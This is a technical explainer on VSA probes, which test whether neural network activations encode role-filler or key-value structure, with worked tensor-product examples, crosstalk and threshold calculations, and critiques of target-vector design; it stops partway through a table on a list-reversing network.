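# VSA probes: testing neural network activations for role-filler and key-value structure

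## What a VSA probe tests, and the vector algebra it needs

A VSA probe tests what a neural network's internal state contains. A researcher states a hypothesis about structured content (for example, that one word is the subject and another the object), writes it as a vector by the rules of a vector symbolic architecture (VSA), and fits a map between the network's internal state and such vectors. If the map still works on inputs outside its training data, and a few controls give the expected results, the researcher has evidence that the network represents the structure. The algebra is much older than the networks researchers now apply it to. It grew out of a debate in the late 1980s and 1990s over whether networks of simple units, which hold everything as patterns of activity, could represent a sentence or a tree.

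*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "cats chase dogs". A language model that reads this sentence represents it as vectors of numbers. Do these vectors encode who chases whom, or only that cats, dogs and chasing are present?

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer it holds one vector per token, called an activation. In the seven language models that McCoy and colleagues study, an activation has between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received instead of replacing it, so each token has a running sum across the layers, which researchers call the residual stream. In these models information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so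 the activation on "cats" cannot contain anything about the later word "dogs". The full stop comes last, so its activation is the natural place to look for information about the whole sentence.

The usual tool for reading an activation is a linear probe. The researcher collects activations for many inputs, labels each input with some property, and fits a linear function that predicts the label. To choose among several classes, the probe computes a score $w_c \cdot h + b_c$ for each class $c$, where $h$ is the activation and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are fitted parameters, and picks the class with the highest score. Researchers choose a linear function because it can only weight the activation's numbers and add them up, so if it predicts well, the information was already accessible in the activation. While a linear probe returns one label, a VSA probe returns a vector that represents a whole structure,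 which the researcher then queries part by part.

### The binding problem

Much work on activations assumes that each concept has its own vector and that an activation is the sum of the vectors of the concepts present. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with two-number vectors. If "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. This works well enough when order doesn't matter. But addition gives the same result in any order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector, as do 4 − 7 and 7 − 4.

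The same thing happens with objects in a scene. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) describes a network that has units for colours and units for shapes. A scene with a red apple and a green pear activates the units for red, green, apple and pear, and a scene with a green apple and a red pear produces the same pattern. This is called the superposition catastrophe. The binding problem is the more general problem of how a network can join pieces of information that belong together.

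Sums of vectors can preserve word order if each combination of word and grammatical position has its own vector, such as one for cats-as-subject and an unrelated one for cats-as-object. McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to work this way because they would have to learn too many vectors. With 50,000 words and 20 positions, a model would need a million vectors, compared with 50,020 if words and positions had separate vectors and a general operation combined them.

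Another solution is to reserve a separate group of units for each position. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English, took a window of seven letters as input and had a separate group of units for each of the seven positions. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, compared such groups to the registers of a computer and considered them unnatural in a network whose strength lies in spreading each item over many units. He proposed spreading the positions over many units too, by giving each position a vector.

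Nearly all later work uses that proposal's terms to describe structure. A role is a position in a structure, such as subject, object or third item, and a filler is the element that occupies it. In "cats chase dogs" the pairs are cats/subject, chase/verb and dogs/object. The choice of roles is part of the hypothesis, and usually more than one choice is reasonable. For example, in *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations*, Smolensky, Lee and colleagues (2016) give the c in the string "acb" either a positional role, as the second symbol, or a contextual role, as the symbol with an a before it and a b after it.

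Sometimes the role is itself content instead of a fixed slot. In a list of countries and their currencies, for example, Mexico is paired with peso, and it is more natural to call Mexico the key and peso the value. The algebra is the same in both cases, and *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) treats "role-filler" and "key-value" as two names for one construction.

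### The operations

*Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025) defines a VSA as a vector space with a product that combines two vectors into another vector in the same space, an "approximate inverse" of that product, and a rule for choosing the vectors that stand for basic symbols. The paper builds a version of the programming language Lisp out of such vectors.

The product binds a role to a filler, or a key to a value, in one vector. Bundling adds several bound pairs together into a single vector. Unbinding applies the inverse of binding: given the bundle and a role, it returns a copy, usually a noisy one, of the filler bound to that role. Cleanup compares this copy with every entry in the codebook, the table that assigns a vector to each concept, and returns the most similar one. For example, suppose a bundle holds three pairs, one of which binds "subject" to "cats". Unbinding the bundle with the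 vector for "subject" gives a vector that is closer to "cats" than to anything else in the codebook, so cleanup returns "cats".

Bundling and binding have opposite effects on similarity, and VSAs depend on this difference. Gayler's *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience* describes it using dot products. The sum $a + b$ has a clearly positive dot product with $a$, whereas the bound vector of $a$ and $b$ has a dot product with $a$ of about zero. A sum of fillers is therefore similar to each filler, but a sum of bound pairs is similar to none of its fillers until it is unbound.

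### Three ways to bind

The schemes most relevant to probes differ in the product they use to bind vectors. Smolensky's tensor product representation (TPR) keeps the product of every filler component with every role component. Plate's *Holographic Reduced Representations* (HRR, 1995) uses circular convolution, an operation from signal processing. Gayler's multiply-add-permute scheme (MAP), first published in 1998, multiplies vectors of +1s and −1s component by component.

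| Scheme | Binding | Unbinding | Size of a bound pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPR (Smolensky) | $(f \otimes r)_{ij} = f_i\, r_j$ | multiply the summed matrix by the role vector | $D_f \times D_r$ |
| HRR (Plate) | $(a \circledast b)_j = \sum_{k} a_k\, b_{j-k}$ | convolve with $a^*$, where $a^*_j = a_{-j}$ | $D$ |
| MAP (Gayler) | $(a \odot b)_j = a_j\, b_j$ | multiply by $a$ again | $D$ |

$D$ is the number of components in a vector ($D_f$ for fillers and $D_r$ for roles, which may differ). Indices in the HRR row wrap around, so the first component follows the last. MAP needs no separate inverse because each component is +1 or −1, and either number times itself is 1.

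Both compressed schemes can be computed from the tensor product. For two vectors $a$ and $b$ with three components each, the tensor product has nine entries, the products $a_ib_j$. Circular convolution adds these up in three groups of three, so the first component of the result is $a_0b_0 + a_2b_1 + a_1b_2$. MAP keeps the three diagonal entries and discards the rest. Kleyko and colleagues recommend thinking of VSAs in general as tensor products projected into a smaller space that retains some of their useful properties. They add that if a VSA must use vectors of fixed size, the TPR is strictly a predecessor of VSAs rather than one of them.

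Tensor products are compressed because they grow quickly with each binding. Binding two vectors of 512 components by the tensor product gives 262,144 numbers, and binding the result to a third vector gives about 134 million. Gayler calls tensor products "thoroughly impractical" for this reason, but he has deeply nested structures in mind, and probes often test for flat ones. With fillers of 50 components and five roles of five components each, the matrix has only 250 entries. This is partly why the tensor product has come back into use for studying activations.

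Both compressed products give the same result in either order: $a \odot b$ equals $b \odot a$. For key-value pairs this is convenient, since one can go from Mexico to peso or from peso to Mexico with the same vector. It is also a trap. Suppose a researcher skips the roles and binds the three words directly, as cats ⊙ chase ⊙ dogs. This is the same vector as dogs ⊙ chase ⊙ cats, and the hypothesis has lost exactly what it was meant to express. (The permutation in MAP, a fixed shuffling of a vector's components, is one remedy: shuffle one of the operands before multiplying, and the order matters again.)

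In Gayler's example of a subtler failure, little ⊙ star + red ⊙ star represents a scene with a little star and a red star. Binding distributes over addition, so this equals (little + red) ⊙ star, which also represents one star that is both little and red. He solves this by giving each object a frame with its own identity vector and binding that vector to everything in the frame. Binding alone doesn't make a hypothesis unambiguous, so before fitting anything, it helps to check on paper which different structures would get the same vector.

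### A tensor product by hand

Leave out the verb and consider two roles and two fillers, with two components each:

$$\text{cats} = (1, 2), \quad \text{dogs} = (3, 1), \quad r_{\text{subj}} = (0.6, 0.8), \quad r_{\text{obj}} = (0.8, -0.6).$$

The role vectors have length 1 and a dot product of 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so they are orthonormal. Binding each filler to its role gives two matrices, and bundling adds them:

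$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 1.2 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 2.4 & -1.8 \\ 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The vectors for cats and dogs aren't visible in the matrix on the right, but multiplying it by the subject's role vector recovers the subject. The first row gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and the second gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for cats. Multiplying by the object's role vector gives (3, 1), the vector for dogs. No cleanup is needed because there is no noise.

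If we swap the animals, the summed matrix has rows (2.6, 1.8) and (2.2, −0.4), and multiplying it by the subject's role vector now gives (3, 1). A plain sum of the fillers is (4, 3) for both sentences.

Why does it work? Multiplying the sum by $r_{\text{subj}}$ leaves each filler weighted by the dot product between its own role and the subject role:

$$\Big(\sum_k f_k \otimes r_k\Big)\, r_{\text{subj}} = \sum_k f_k\, (r_k \cdot r_{\text{subj}}).$$

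Orthonormal roles make these weights 1 for the subject and 0 for everything else. If the roles overlap, other fillers also get nonzero weights. Take $r_{\text{subj}} = (1, 0)$ and $r_{\text{obj}} = (1, 1)$, whose dot product is 1. The summed matrix then has rows (4, 3) and (3, 1), and multiplying it by the subject's role vector gives (4, 3), which is the unordered sum cats + dogs.

The information is still there, however. Smolensky and colleagues show that unbinding stays exact as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Each role vector is replaced by an unbinding vector, which has a dot product of 1 with its own role and 0 with every other role. For the subject this is (1, −1), and multiplying by it gives (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), which is cats again. For the object it is (0, 1), which gives (3, 1). Linear independence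 requires role vectors with at least $n$ components for $n$ roles. If two roles share one vector, no unbinding vector can separate them, and the TPR records only which contents they hold, not which role each one fills.

NETtalk's pools fit in here as a special case. With the role vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the summed matrix simply has cats in its first column and dogs in its second. The rotated roles of the main example hold the same information, spread over all four entries. An activation is a plain vector and not a matrix, and nobody would expect its coordinates to line up with a researcher's choice of roles. McCoy and colleagues therefore pass the summed matrix through one more fitted linear step:

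$$h \approx W\Big(\sum_k f_k \otimes r_k\Big) + b,$$

where the matrix $W$ and the offset $b$ stretch, rotate and shift the result into the activation's own space.

### Why compressed unbinding is approximate

HRR and MAP have no exactly orthogonal roles to rely on. They use random vectors and let high dimension do the work.

If two vectors have $D$ components, each independently +1 or −1 with equal chance, the cosine of the angle between them is the sum of the $D$ products $a_i b_i$, divided by $D$. Each product is also +1 or −1 with equal chance, so it has mean 0 and variance 1. The sum therefore has variance $D$, and the cosine has variance $1/D$. The cosine's typical size is $1/\sqrt{D}$, which is about 0.32 for ten components, 0.03 for a thousand, and 0.01 for ten thousand. Random vectors with normally distributed components behave in much the same way. A space of $D$ dimensions has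 room for only $D$ exactly orthogonal directions, but as Kleyko and colleagues explain, the number of nearly orthogonal ones grows exponentially with $D$, so a codebook can hold far more concepts than its vectors have components. Bound pairs share this property, and *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (2020) derives a limit on their overlap that grows only logarithmically with the number of possible pairs.

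Now unbind a MAP bundle of two pairs, $s = k_1 \odot v_1 + k_2 \odot v_2$, with the first key:

$$k_1 \odot s = v_1 + k_1 \odot k_2 \odot v_2.$$

Unbinding returns the wanted value intact, plus a leftover term from the other pair, called crosstalk. Crosstalk is a product of three random vectors, so it looks like another random vector and is nearly orthogonal to everything in the codebook.

We can use the same variance calculation to estimate how much crosstalk makes cleanup fail. If similarity is the dot product divided by $D$ and the bundle holds $m$ pairs, the right value scores 1 on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(m-1)/D}$, and each wrong codebook entry scores 0 on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{m/D}$. With three pairs, 512 components and 1,000 codebook entries, the right value scores about 1 ± 0.06 and the best of the 999 wrong ones about 0.25, so cleanup practically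 never fails. With a hundred pairs in the same 512 components, the standard deviation rises to 0.44, the best wrong entry typically scores around 1.4, and cleanup fails most of the time. Kleyko and colleagues make this argument exact by computing the probability that one draw from the "right" distribution exceeds all the draws from the "wrong" one. Their predictions closely matched simulations of MAP and two other schemes, with 256-component vectors and a codebook of 64 entries.

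HRR is noisier than MAP. In MAP, a single pair unbinds perfectly, so all the noise comes from the other pairs. HRR adds noise even when there is only one pair, because convolving with $a^*$ only approximately undoes convolving with $a$. Plate calculates that the noise in each component has a variance close to $1/D$, about the same as the variance of the component itself. The recovered vector is therefore roughly half signal and half noise, with a cosine of about 0.7 to the original. The correct codebook entry is still easy to identify, because wrong entries have cosines near zero. Plate notes that such a memory stores enough information to recognise a vector but too little to reconstruct it. Identifying three pairs drawn from 1,024 items takes slightly less than 60 bits, which 512 numbers can easily store.

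A VSA probe can therefore give a wrong answer either because the activation lacks the structure or because the algebra lost it in crosstalk. Researchers can easily measure the second cause without a neural network by building the target vectors, unbinding them directly, and counting the errors. These figures also assume independent random vectors. If cats and dogs have similar vectors in the codebook, as they would in a learned codebook, less noise is enough to confuse them.

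### From the algebra to a test

Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) propose in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, works by VSA-like operations. In their account, its layers add nearly orthogonal concept vectors to the residual stream, and its weight matrices bind and unbind them. In the smallest GPT-2, unweighted sums of such vectors matched the input weights of over 80% of first-layer neurons with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, but in the middle layers only 30 to 50% of neurons reached even 0.3. A VSA probe can work even if this proposal is false, because it needs only a dependable relation between the activations and the vectors that express the hypothesis.

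A researcher can fit that relation in either direction. The Hyperdimensional Probe of Bronzini and colleagues learns a map from the activation to the VSA vector and then unbinds the output. DISCOVER, a method from McCoy and colleagues, starts from the roles and fillers and learns to rebuild the activation.

These tests are different but easy to confuse. The activation on a full stop presumably contains much besides who chased whom, such as the topic, the tense and guesses about the next word. A map from activation to VSA vector can ignore all of that, so its success shows only that the activation contains at least what the hypothesis describes, and possibly much more. With a map from VSA vector to activation, anything that varies in the activation and is missing from the hypothesis appears as error. But success in this direction doesn't show whether the hypothesis contains too much. Suppose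 a network's activation is the plain sum cats + dogs. In the worked example, multiplying the summed matrix by $r_{\text{subj}} + r_{\text{obj}}$ gives exactly that sum, so a role-filler description would rebuild this orderless activation perfectly. A good fit is therefore informative only when compared with the fit of a description without roles.

Whichever direction the map runs, there are three claims to test, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another. The first is that the structure is decodable, meaning that a fitted map can recover the right filler for each role on new inputs. The second is that the structure is bound, meaning that the map isn't just working from a list of contents. The third is that the network uses the structure.

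A map can decode the subject of a sentence from an activation that doesn't bind the word to the subject role. For example, if an activation held only the unordered words "chefs", "cook" and "onions", a map could name the subject correctly because only chefs can cook. Similarly, if cats are the subject in nine-tenths of the training sentences, "cats" is a good guess whenever cats are present. Using sentences in which either noun is equally likely to be the subject, such as "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", removes these shortcuts.

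Evidence that a network binds fillers to roles also doesn't show that it uses those bindings. A probe can find information in the activations that no later layer uses. To test whether the network uses it, a researcher has to change the activation and observe the output. McCoy and colleagues give a model "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and edit its internal representation so that "clever" moves from the subject's adjective to the object's. The model then behaves as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

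## Writing the hypothesis as a target vector

Before fitting the probe, the researcher builds a target vector for each training input to express what the hypothesis claims about that input. The researcher chooses which elements count as fillers, whether each filler is paired with a fixed role or with a key that has its own content, which operation binds them, how many components the vectors have, and whether to keep only the signs of the components in the final sum. These choices determine which inputs have the same target. The probe can't test any difference between those inputs, however well it fits.

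Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, train their probe on analogies such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso". They multiply the vectors of each key and value component by component, add the two products, and keep only the signs:

$$y = \text{sign}(\text{Denmark} \odot \text{krone} + \text{Mexico} \odot \text{peso}).$$

### Which elements are fillers

The codebook of Bronzini and colleagues has a random vector for each of the 2,996 distinct words in their analogies. Random vectors make all words equally different. "Saw" is as far from "seeing" as it is from "peso", so a map that recovers the right verb in the wrong tense gets no credit for it. (Learned vectors can encode such similarities.)

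The same goes for numbers. In analogies like "80 is to 160 as 98 is to", the probe found no concept in about 90% of cases, averaged over two models. Bronzini and colleagues suggest that numerical analogies are rare in the models' training data. The codebook may also contribute, because it would have no entry for an activation that encoded "a bit under 200" rather than exactly 196.

The choice of fillers also determines whether the hypothesis concerns only the text or also the model's answer. The language model's input is "Denmark : krone = Mexico :", which doesn't include "peso", but the target does. If the probe recovers "peso", the model may have worked out the answer, or the probe may have decoded "Mexico" and supplied the currency itself. The second explanation is plausible because the probe is a neural network with 55 to 71 million parameters, and the same country and currency recur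 in many training analogies. A target made only of words from the input would avoid this ambiguity, but it couldn't test whether the model has the answer.

### One sentence under three hypotheses

Take "cats chase dogs" again. Three hypotheses about its structure give three targets:

- Positional roles: cats ⊙ first + chase ⊙ second + dogs ⊙ third
- Grammatical roles: cats ⊙ subject + chase ⊙ verb + dogs ⊙ object
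- No roles: cats + chase + dogs

Each word here stands for a random vector of +1s and −1s. The three sums share no terms, so the cosine between any two is close to zero.

"First" and "subject" are just names for two random vectors. If every training sentence has the order subject, verb, object, then renaming "first" as "subject", "second" as "verb" and "third" as "object" turns the positional hypothesis into the grammatical one, so the two probes will get the same scores, apart from chance. To tell the hypotheses apart, the researcher needs sentences whose targets coincide under one hypothesis and differ under another. The table gives the cosine between the target for "cats chase dogs" and the targets for two other sentences. The targets count only the positions of the three content words, and the sums are unquantised.

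| Compared with "cats chase dogs" | Positional roles | Grammatical roles | No roles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "dogs chase cats" | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| "it is dogs that cats chase" | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first comparison separates both role hypotheses from the one without roles, but only the second separates position from grammar. A passive sentence wouldn't separate position from grammar either, because in "dogs are chased by cats" the dogs are both the first noun and the grammatical subject. The passive can separate the grammatical subject from the one doing the chasing, but that is a different pair of hypotheses.

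Bronzini and colleagues use targets without roles in their second experiment, on question answering. For example, the target for the partial question "What was the name of the ship that Napoleon" is name + ship + Napoleon. This lets them track which concepts are present before and after the model writes its answer. But the target would be the same if the question were about a ship named Napoleon, so the experiment can't show whether the model distinguishes the two meanings.

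### Fixed roles or keys with content

A role can itself be built from fillers. In "acb", Smolensky and colleagues represent the contextual role of c by binding the vectors for a and b, so the whole string becomes $c \otimes (a \otimes b)$. Key-value targets are a simpler case, in which one filler acts as the role of another.

The four words of an analogy can be ordered in 24 ways, and the choice of encoding determines how many of these orders get different targets. With four fixed roles (first key, first value, second key, second value), each order gets its own target. Without roles, all 24 share one target. Two key-value pairs bound by elementwise multiplication give three targets, one for each way of dividing four words into two pairs. Bronzini and colleagues' target therefore encodes that Mexico goes with peso and Denmark with krone. It can't be used to test whether the model represents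 Denmark as the example and Mexico as the question, because swapping the two pairs leaves the sum unchanged.

It also contains nothing for the relation between the words. If a model knows that the peso is Mexico's currency, and not its capital or its language, this target has no place for that knowledge. Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020), in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, describe a country by a record that does name its relations:

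$$\text{USA record} = \text{name} \odot \text{USA} + \text{currency} \odot \text{dollar} + \text{capital} \odot \text{Washington}.$$

Unbinding this record with "currency" gives the dollar. But adding a similar record for Mexico brings back the problem of the little star and the red star, because the sum doesn't show which currency belongs to which country. Keys keep that information, and a researcher who needs both roles and keys can multiply all three vectors together, as in currency ⊙ Mexico ⊙ peso.

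### Direction within a pair

Elementwise multiplication is commutative, so a probe with key-value targets can't show whether the model distinguishes "the currency of Mexico" from "the country of the peso". In the analogy experiment, Bronzini and colleagues enlarge their corpus from 114,099 to 395,944 inputs, partly by swapping keys with values. The swapped text produces a different activation but has the same target, which trains the map to ignore the difference.

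It is tempting to repair this by marking each word with a role vector before binding the pair, but that fails:

$$(\text{key} \odot \text{Mexico}) \odot (\text{value} \odot \text{peso}) = \text{key} \odot \text{value} \odot \text{Mexico} \odot \text{peso}.$$

Swapping Mexico and peso still leaves the right-hand side unchanged. Role vectors remove this symmetry only if each one binds to a single word and the results are added, as in key ⊙ Mexico + value ⊙ peso. With two pairs, each pair then needs its own role vectors, which brings back the hypothesis with four fixed roles.

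MAP's permutation, $\Pi$, adds a direction to the bound pair, which becomes Mexico ⊙ Π(peso). Multiplying by Mexico gives Π(peso), and reversing the permutation gives peso. Treating peso as the key gives noise, so a researcher can query the pair in both directions and compare the scores. Torchhd, a software library for VSAs, uses this construction to encode directed graphs.

Another solution is to bind by matrix multiplication, which isn't commutative. Two of the eleven VSAs that Schlegel and colleagues compare do this. Binding this way takes on the order of $D^2$ steps for vectors of $D$ components, against $D$ for elementwise multiplication. Either is practical for a target of a few thousand components, but the permutation is simpler.

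Elementwise multiplication also loses the identity of a word paired with itself. In an analogy about plurals, "sheep : sheep" becomes sheep ⊙ sheep, a vector of all +1s, and "deer : deer" gives the same vector. Permuting one of the two vectors before multiplying solves this problem too.

The choice of binding operation is a weaker claim about the network than the choice of roles, because the map only has to translate whatever format the network uses into the target vector. Comparing how well different operations describe the activations requires a map from target vectors to activations.

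### How many dimensions

The earlier estimate of crosstalk used dot products, but most probes score by cosine, which makes the arithmetic simpler. Unbinding a MAP bundle of $k$ pairs gives a vector whose cosine with the right codebook entry is about $1/\sqrt{k}$. Its cosine with a wrong entry is about 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{D}$, so adding pairs weakens the signal without changing the noise.

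Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, call the distance between the right and wrong averages, measured in standard deviations of the noise, the sensitivity $s$. Here it is about $\sqrt{D/k}$. If the codebook has $N$ entries, the probability that cleanup picks the right one is

$$p = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(h)\, \big[\Phi(h + s)\big]^{N-1}\, dh,$$

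where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution function. For each possible score of the right entry, the bracket gives the probability that all $N-1$ wrong entries score lower. When $s$ is 0, the formula gives $1/N$, which is pure guessing.

The formula agrees well with simulation. Schlegel and colleagues needed about 490 components to recover 15 bundled pairs almost perfectly from a codebook of 1,000 random vectors. With these numbers, $s$ is 5.7 and the formula gives a probability of 99%, which is the accuracy they require elsewhere in the same experiment.

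Since $s$ depends on $D/k$, twice as many pairs need twice as many components. *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2021) confirms this linear growth for most of the schemes it tests, though not for HRR. It also finds that errors increase slowly until the bundle reaches its capacity, and then rapidly. The size of the codebook matters much less, because *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (2015) shows that for a fixed number of bundled vectors, the number of other vectors one can distinguish them from grows exponentially with $D$.

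Cleanup always returns something, even from a vector that contains no concept at all. A probe that is supposed to report "nothing found" needs a threshold. Bronzini and colleagues set theirs at a cosine of 0.1, with $D = 4096$ and $N = 2{,}996$. The standard deviation of a random cosine is then 1/64, or 0.0156, so the threshold lies 6.4 standard deviations above zero. A single random entry exceeds it with a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-11}$. For the whole codebook, the probability of a false match is

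$$1 - \Phi(6.4)^{2996} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{-7},$$

or about one query in four million. Even a codebook a thousand times larger would give only one false match in some 4,000 queries.

Bronzini and colleagues justify the threshold by experiment, but theory leads to a similar value. Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, prove that certain thresholds separate members of a quantised bundle from non-members, provided $D$ is large enough for the number of items. Putting in 4,096 components, 2,996 symbols and a 1% chance of any error gives a cosine of 0.08 for a bundle of single vectors and 0.11 for a bundle of key-value pairs. (The result for pairs assumes that no symbol is both a key and a value, and that each key occurs only once in the bundle.)

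Whether a threshold of 0.1 is high enough depends on the dimension. With 256 components, 0.1 would be only 1.6 standard deviations above zero, and a random vector would match about 160 of the 2,996 entries. The researcher would have to raise the threshold to 0.4 to get the same protection against chance matches.

A high threshold also causes misses. Without quantising, the right entry's cosine falls to 0.1 when the bundle holds 100 pairs, and the probe then misses half of the right entries. With two pairs the cosine is 0.71, or 45 standard deviations, so misses aren't a concern. If the map reproduced its targets exactly, 256 components would be plenty for two pairs. The extra components allow for errors in the map. For example, if the map's output has a cosine of only 0.3 with the target and is otherwise random, the right entry still scores about 0.21, far above the threshold.

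The rest of a real map's output isn't random, though. A map that has learned little tends to output an average of its training targets, which contains the vectors of frequent words and pairs. These vectors can pass the threshold on any input. The one-in-four-million figure covers only chance similarity between random vectors, not matches that occur because the map has learned which answers are common.

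### What quantising adds

Taking the sign of each component returns the bundle to the same space as the codebook, where every component is +1 or −1. It also turns the fit into $D$ yes-or-no predictions, so standard methods for training classifiers are a good fit. Bronzini and colleagues use one of these methods and add a small penalty on the squared error.

Quantising the bundle weakens the signal. For large $k$, the cosine between a quantised bundle and each of its $k$ pairs is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi k)}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{k}$, so keeping the same sensitivity takes $\pi/2 \approx 1.57$ times as many components. Schlegel and colleagues needed 780 components for 15 pairs with quantisation and 490 without, a ratio of 1.59.

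The bundle should be quantised only once, after all the vectors have been added. Clarkson and colleagues consider what happens if one takes signs after every addition. The first vector's cosine with the bundle halves at each step, falling to 0.5 after the second vector is added, 0.25 after the third and 0.06 after the fifth, which is below a threshold of 0.1. If five vectors are added together and quantised once, each keeps a cosine of 0.38.

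With an even number of pairs, some components of the sum are exactly zero, and the researcher has to decide how to handle them. With two pairs, half of all components are zero. Schlegel et al. and Clarkson et al. replace each zero with +1 or −1 at random. The software library pyhdc leaves the zeros as they are. Torchhd's *hard_quantize* gives +1 only to components greater than zero, so zeros become −1. In its documentation, for example, [2, 0, −2, 0, 2, 0] becomes [1, −1, −1, −1, 1, −1]. Torchhd's *normalize*, now recommended in its place, also turns zeros into −1 in its example for MAP vectors.

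Sending ties to −1 has consequences that one can work out exactly. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two bound pairs, for example $a$ = Denmark ⊙ krone and $b$ = Mexico ⊙ peso. Each component of the quantised target is +1 if $a$ and $b$ are both +1 there, and −1 otherwise. The following formula reproduces this rule:

$$\text{sign}(a + b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a + b + a \odot b - 1).$$

There are three cases to check. If both components are +1, the formula gives (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/2 = 1. If they differ, it gives (0 − 1 − 1)/2 = −1. If both are −1, it gives (−2 + 1 − 1)/2 = −1.

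The target thus contains two terms that were not in the hypothesis: a constant, which lowers every component by a half, and the product of the two pairs. For random vectors, all four terms are nearly orthogonal and equally long. The cosine between the target and each pair is therefore 0.5, compared with 0.71 before quantising, and the two extra terms account for half of the target's squared length. Three quarters of the components are −1, so a constant vector of −1s also has a cosine of about 0.5 with every such target, which sets a floor for the scores.

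The by-products show up again after unbinding. Multiplying the target by Mexico gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{peso} + \text{Denmark} \odot \text{krone} \odot \text{Mexico} + \text{Denmark} \odot \text{krone} \odot \text{peso} - \text{Mexico}).$$

Peso has a cosine of 0.5 with this vector, as it should, while Mexico has a cosine of −0.5. The negative cosine is harmless as long as cleanup selects the highest value rather than the largest absolute value.

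The product term is a bigger problem. Multiplying the target by all three context words, Denmark ⊙ krone ⊙ Mexico, again gives a vector with a cosine of 0.5 with peso. The target then appears to bind all four words together, though the hypothesis contains only two separate pairs. Bronzini and colleagues try combinations of context words when unbinding, and they report recovering the answer together with the whole context in about 2% of cases. They take a higher rate of such cases in one model, OLMo-2, as a sign of a richer representation. If their combinations are products and they set ties to −1, the quantised target could produce these cases by itself.

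Product terms also make the target harder for a linear map to produce. Suppose an activation is a sum of one contribution from each pair. A linear map can turn it into $a$, $b$ and the constant, but it can't produce $a \odot b$, which depends on both pairs at once. The cosine between the map's output and the target then can't exceed $\sqrt{3/4}$, about 0.87, even if the activation encodes both pairs perfectly. Taking the signs of the map's output removes this limit, and so does using a nonlinear map, such as the three-layer network of Bronzini and colleagues.

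| Rule for ties, two pairs | Resulting target | Cosine with each pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always −1 | $(a + b + a \odot b - 1)/2$ | 0.50 |
| Random sign | $(a + b)/2$, with random signs where it is 0 | 0.50 |
| Left at 0 | $(a + b)/2$ | 0.71 |

Breaking ties with random signs removes the constant and the product on average. But if the researcher draws new signs for each input, half of the target's components are random and no map can predict them, so the best achievable cosine is 0.71. Leaving ties at zero avoids both problems, and for two pairs it gives half the unquantised sum. With three pairs there are no ties and no constant, but the quantised target, $(a + b + c - a \odot b \odot c)/2$, still contains a product.

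## Rebuilding activations from roles and fillers

The Hyperdimensional Probe maps an activation to a target vector. A reconstruction model runs in the opposite direction: it takes a list of role-filler pairs and predicts the activation.

$$\hat h = W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_k f_k \otimes r_k\Big) + b.$$

Here "vec" flattens the summed matrix into one long vector. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, stores the activations and does not change the network afterwards. Gradient descent then adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ to minimize the average squared distance between $\hat h$ and the stored activation $h$. The researcher chooses only the vector sizes and which filler occupies which role in each input.

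It may sound as if such a model could fit anything, but the sum restricts it a lot. Each pair contributes one vector, $W\,\mathrm{vec}(f \otimes r)$, which is the same whatever else the input contains. McCoy and colleagues give an example with lists of letters. If the roles are positions counted from the left, the reconstructions must obey

$$\hat h(\text{QMZ}) - \hat h(\text{QS}) + \hat h(\text{VS}) = \hat h(\text{VMZ}),$$

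because everything on the left cancels except V in first place, M in second and Z in third. If a network encoded the first letter differently depending on the second, its activations would break this equation, and no choice of vectors could repair the fit.

The outer product often adds no restriction of its own. If the filler vectors have at least as many components as there are fillers, and likewise for the roles, training can make the filler vectors linearly independent and the role vectors too. $W$ can then give every pair an arbitrary vector, so the model becomes a linear regression with one yes-or-no variable per pair. In that case, a good fit shows that the activation is a sum of contributions from pairs, but not that the network composes each pair from a reusable filler and role. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge such degenerate solutions and check for them with held-out pairs.

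### A network that reverses lists

The running example for DISCOVER is a small recurrent network that reverses lists of letters. Its encoder reads a list such as Q M Z one letter at a time, updating a vector of 64 numbers after each letter. The decoder receives only the final vector and writes Z M Q. McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies on 50,000 lists of one to six letters, and none made errors on new lists. The final vector must therefore hold both the letters and their order, but this accuracy doesn't show how the vector encodes them.

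They tried five role schemes, shown here for the list Q M Z.

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left-to-right | 1 | 2 | 3 |
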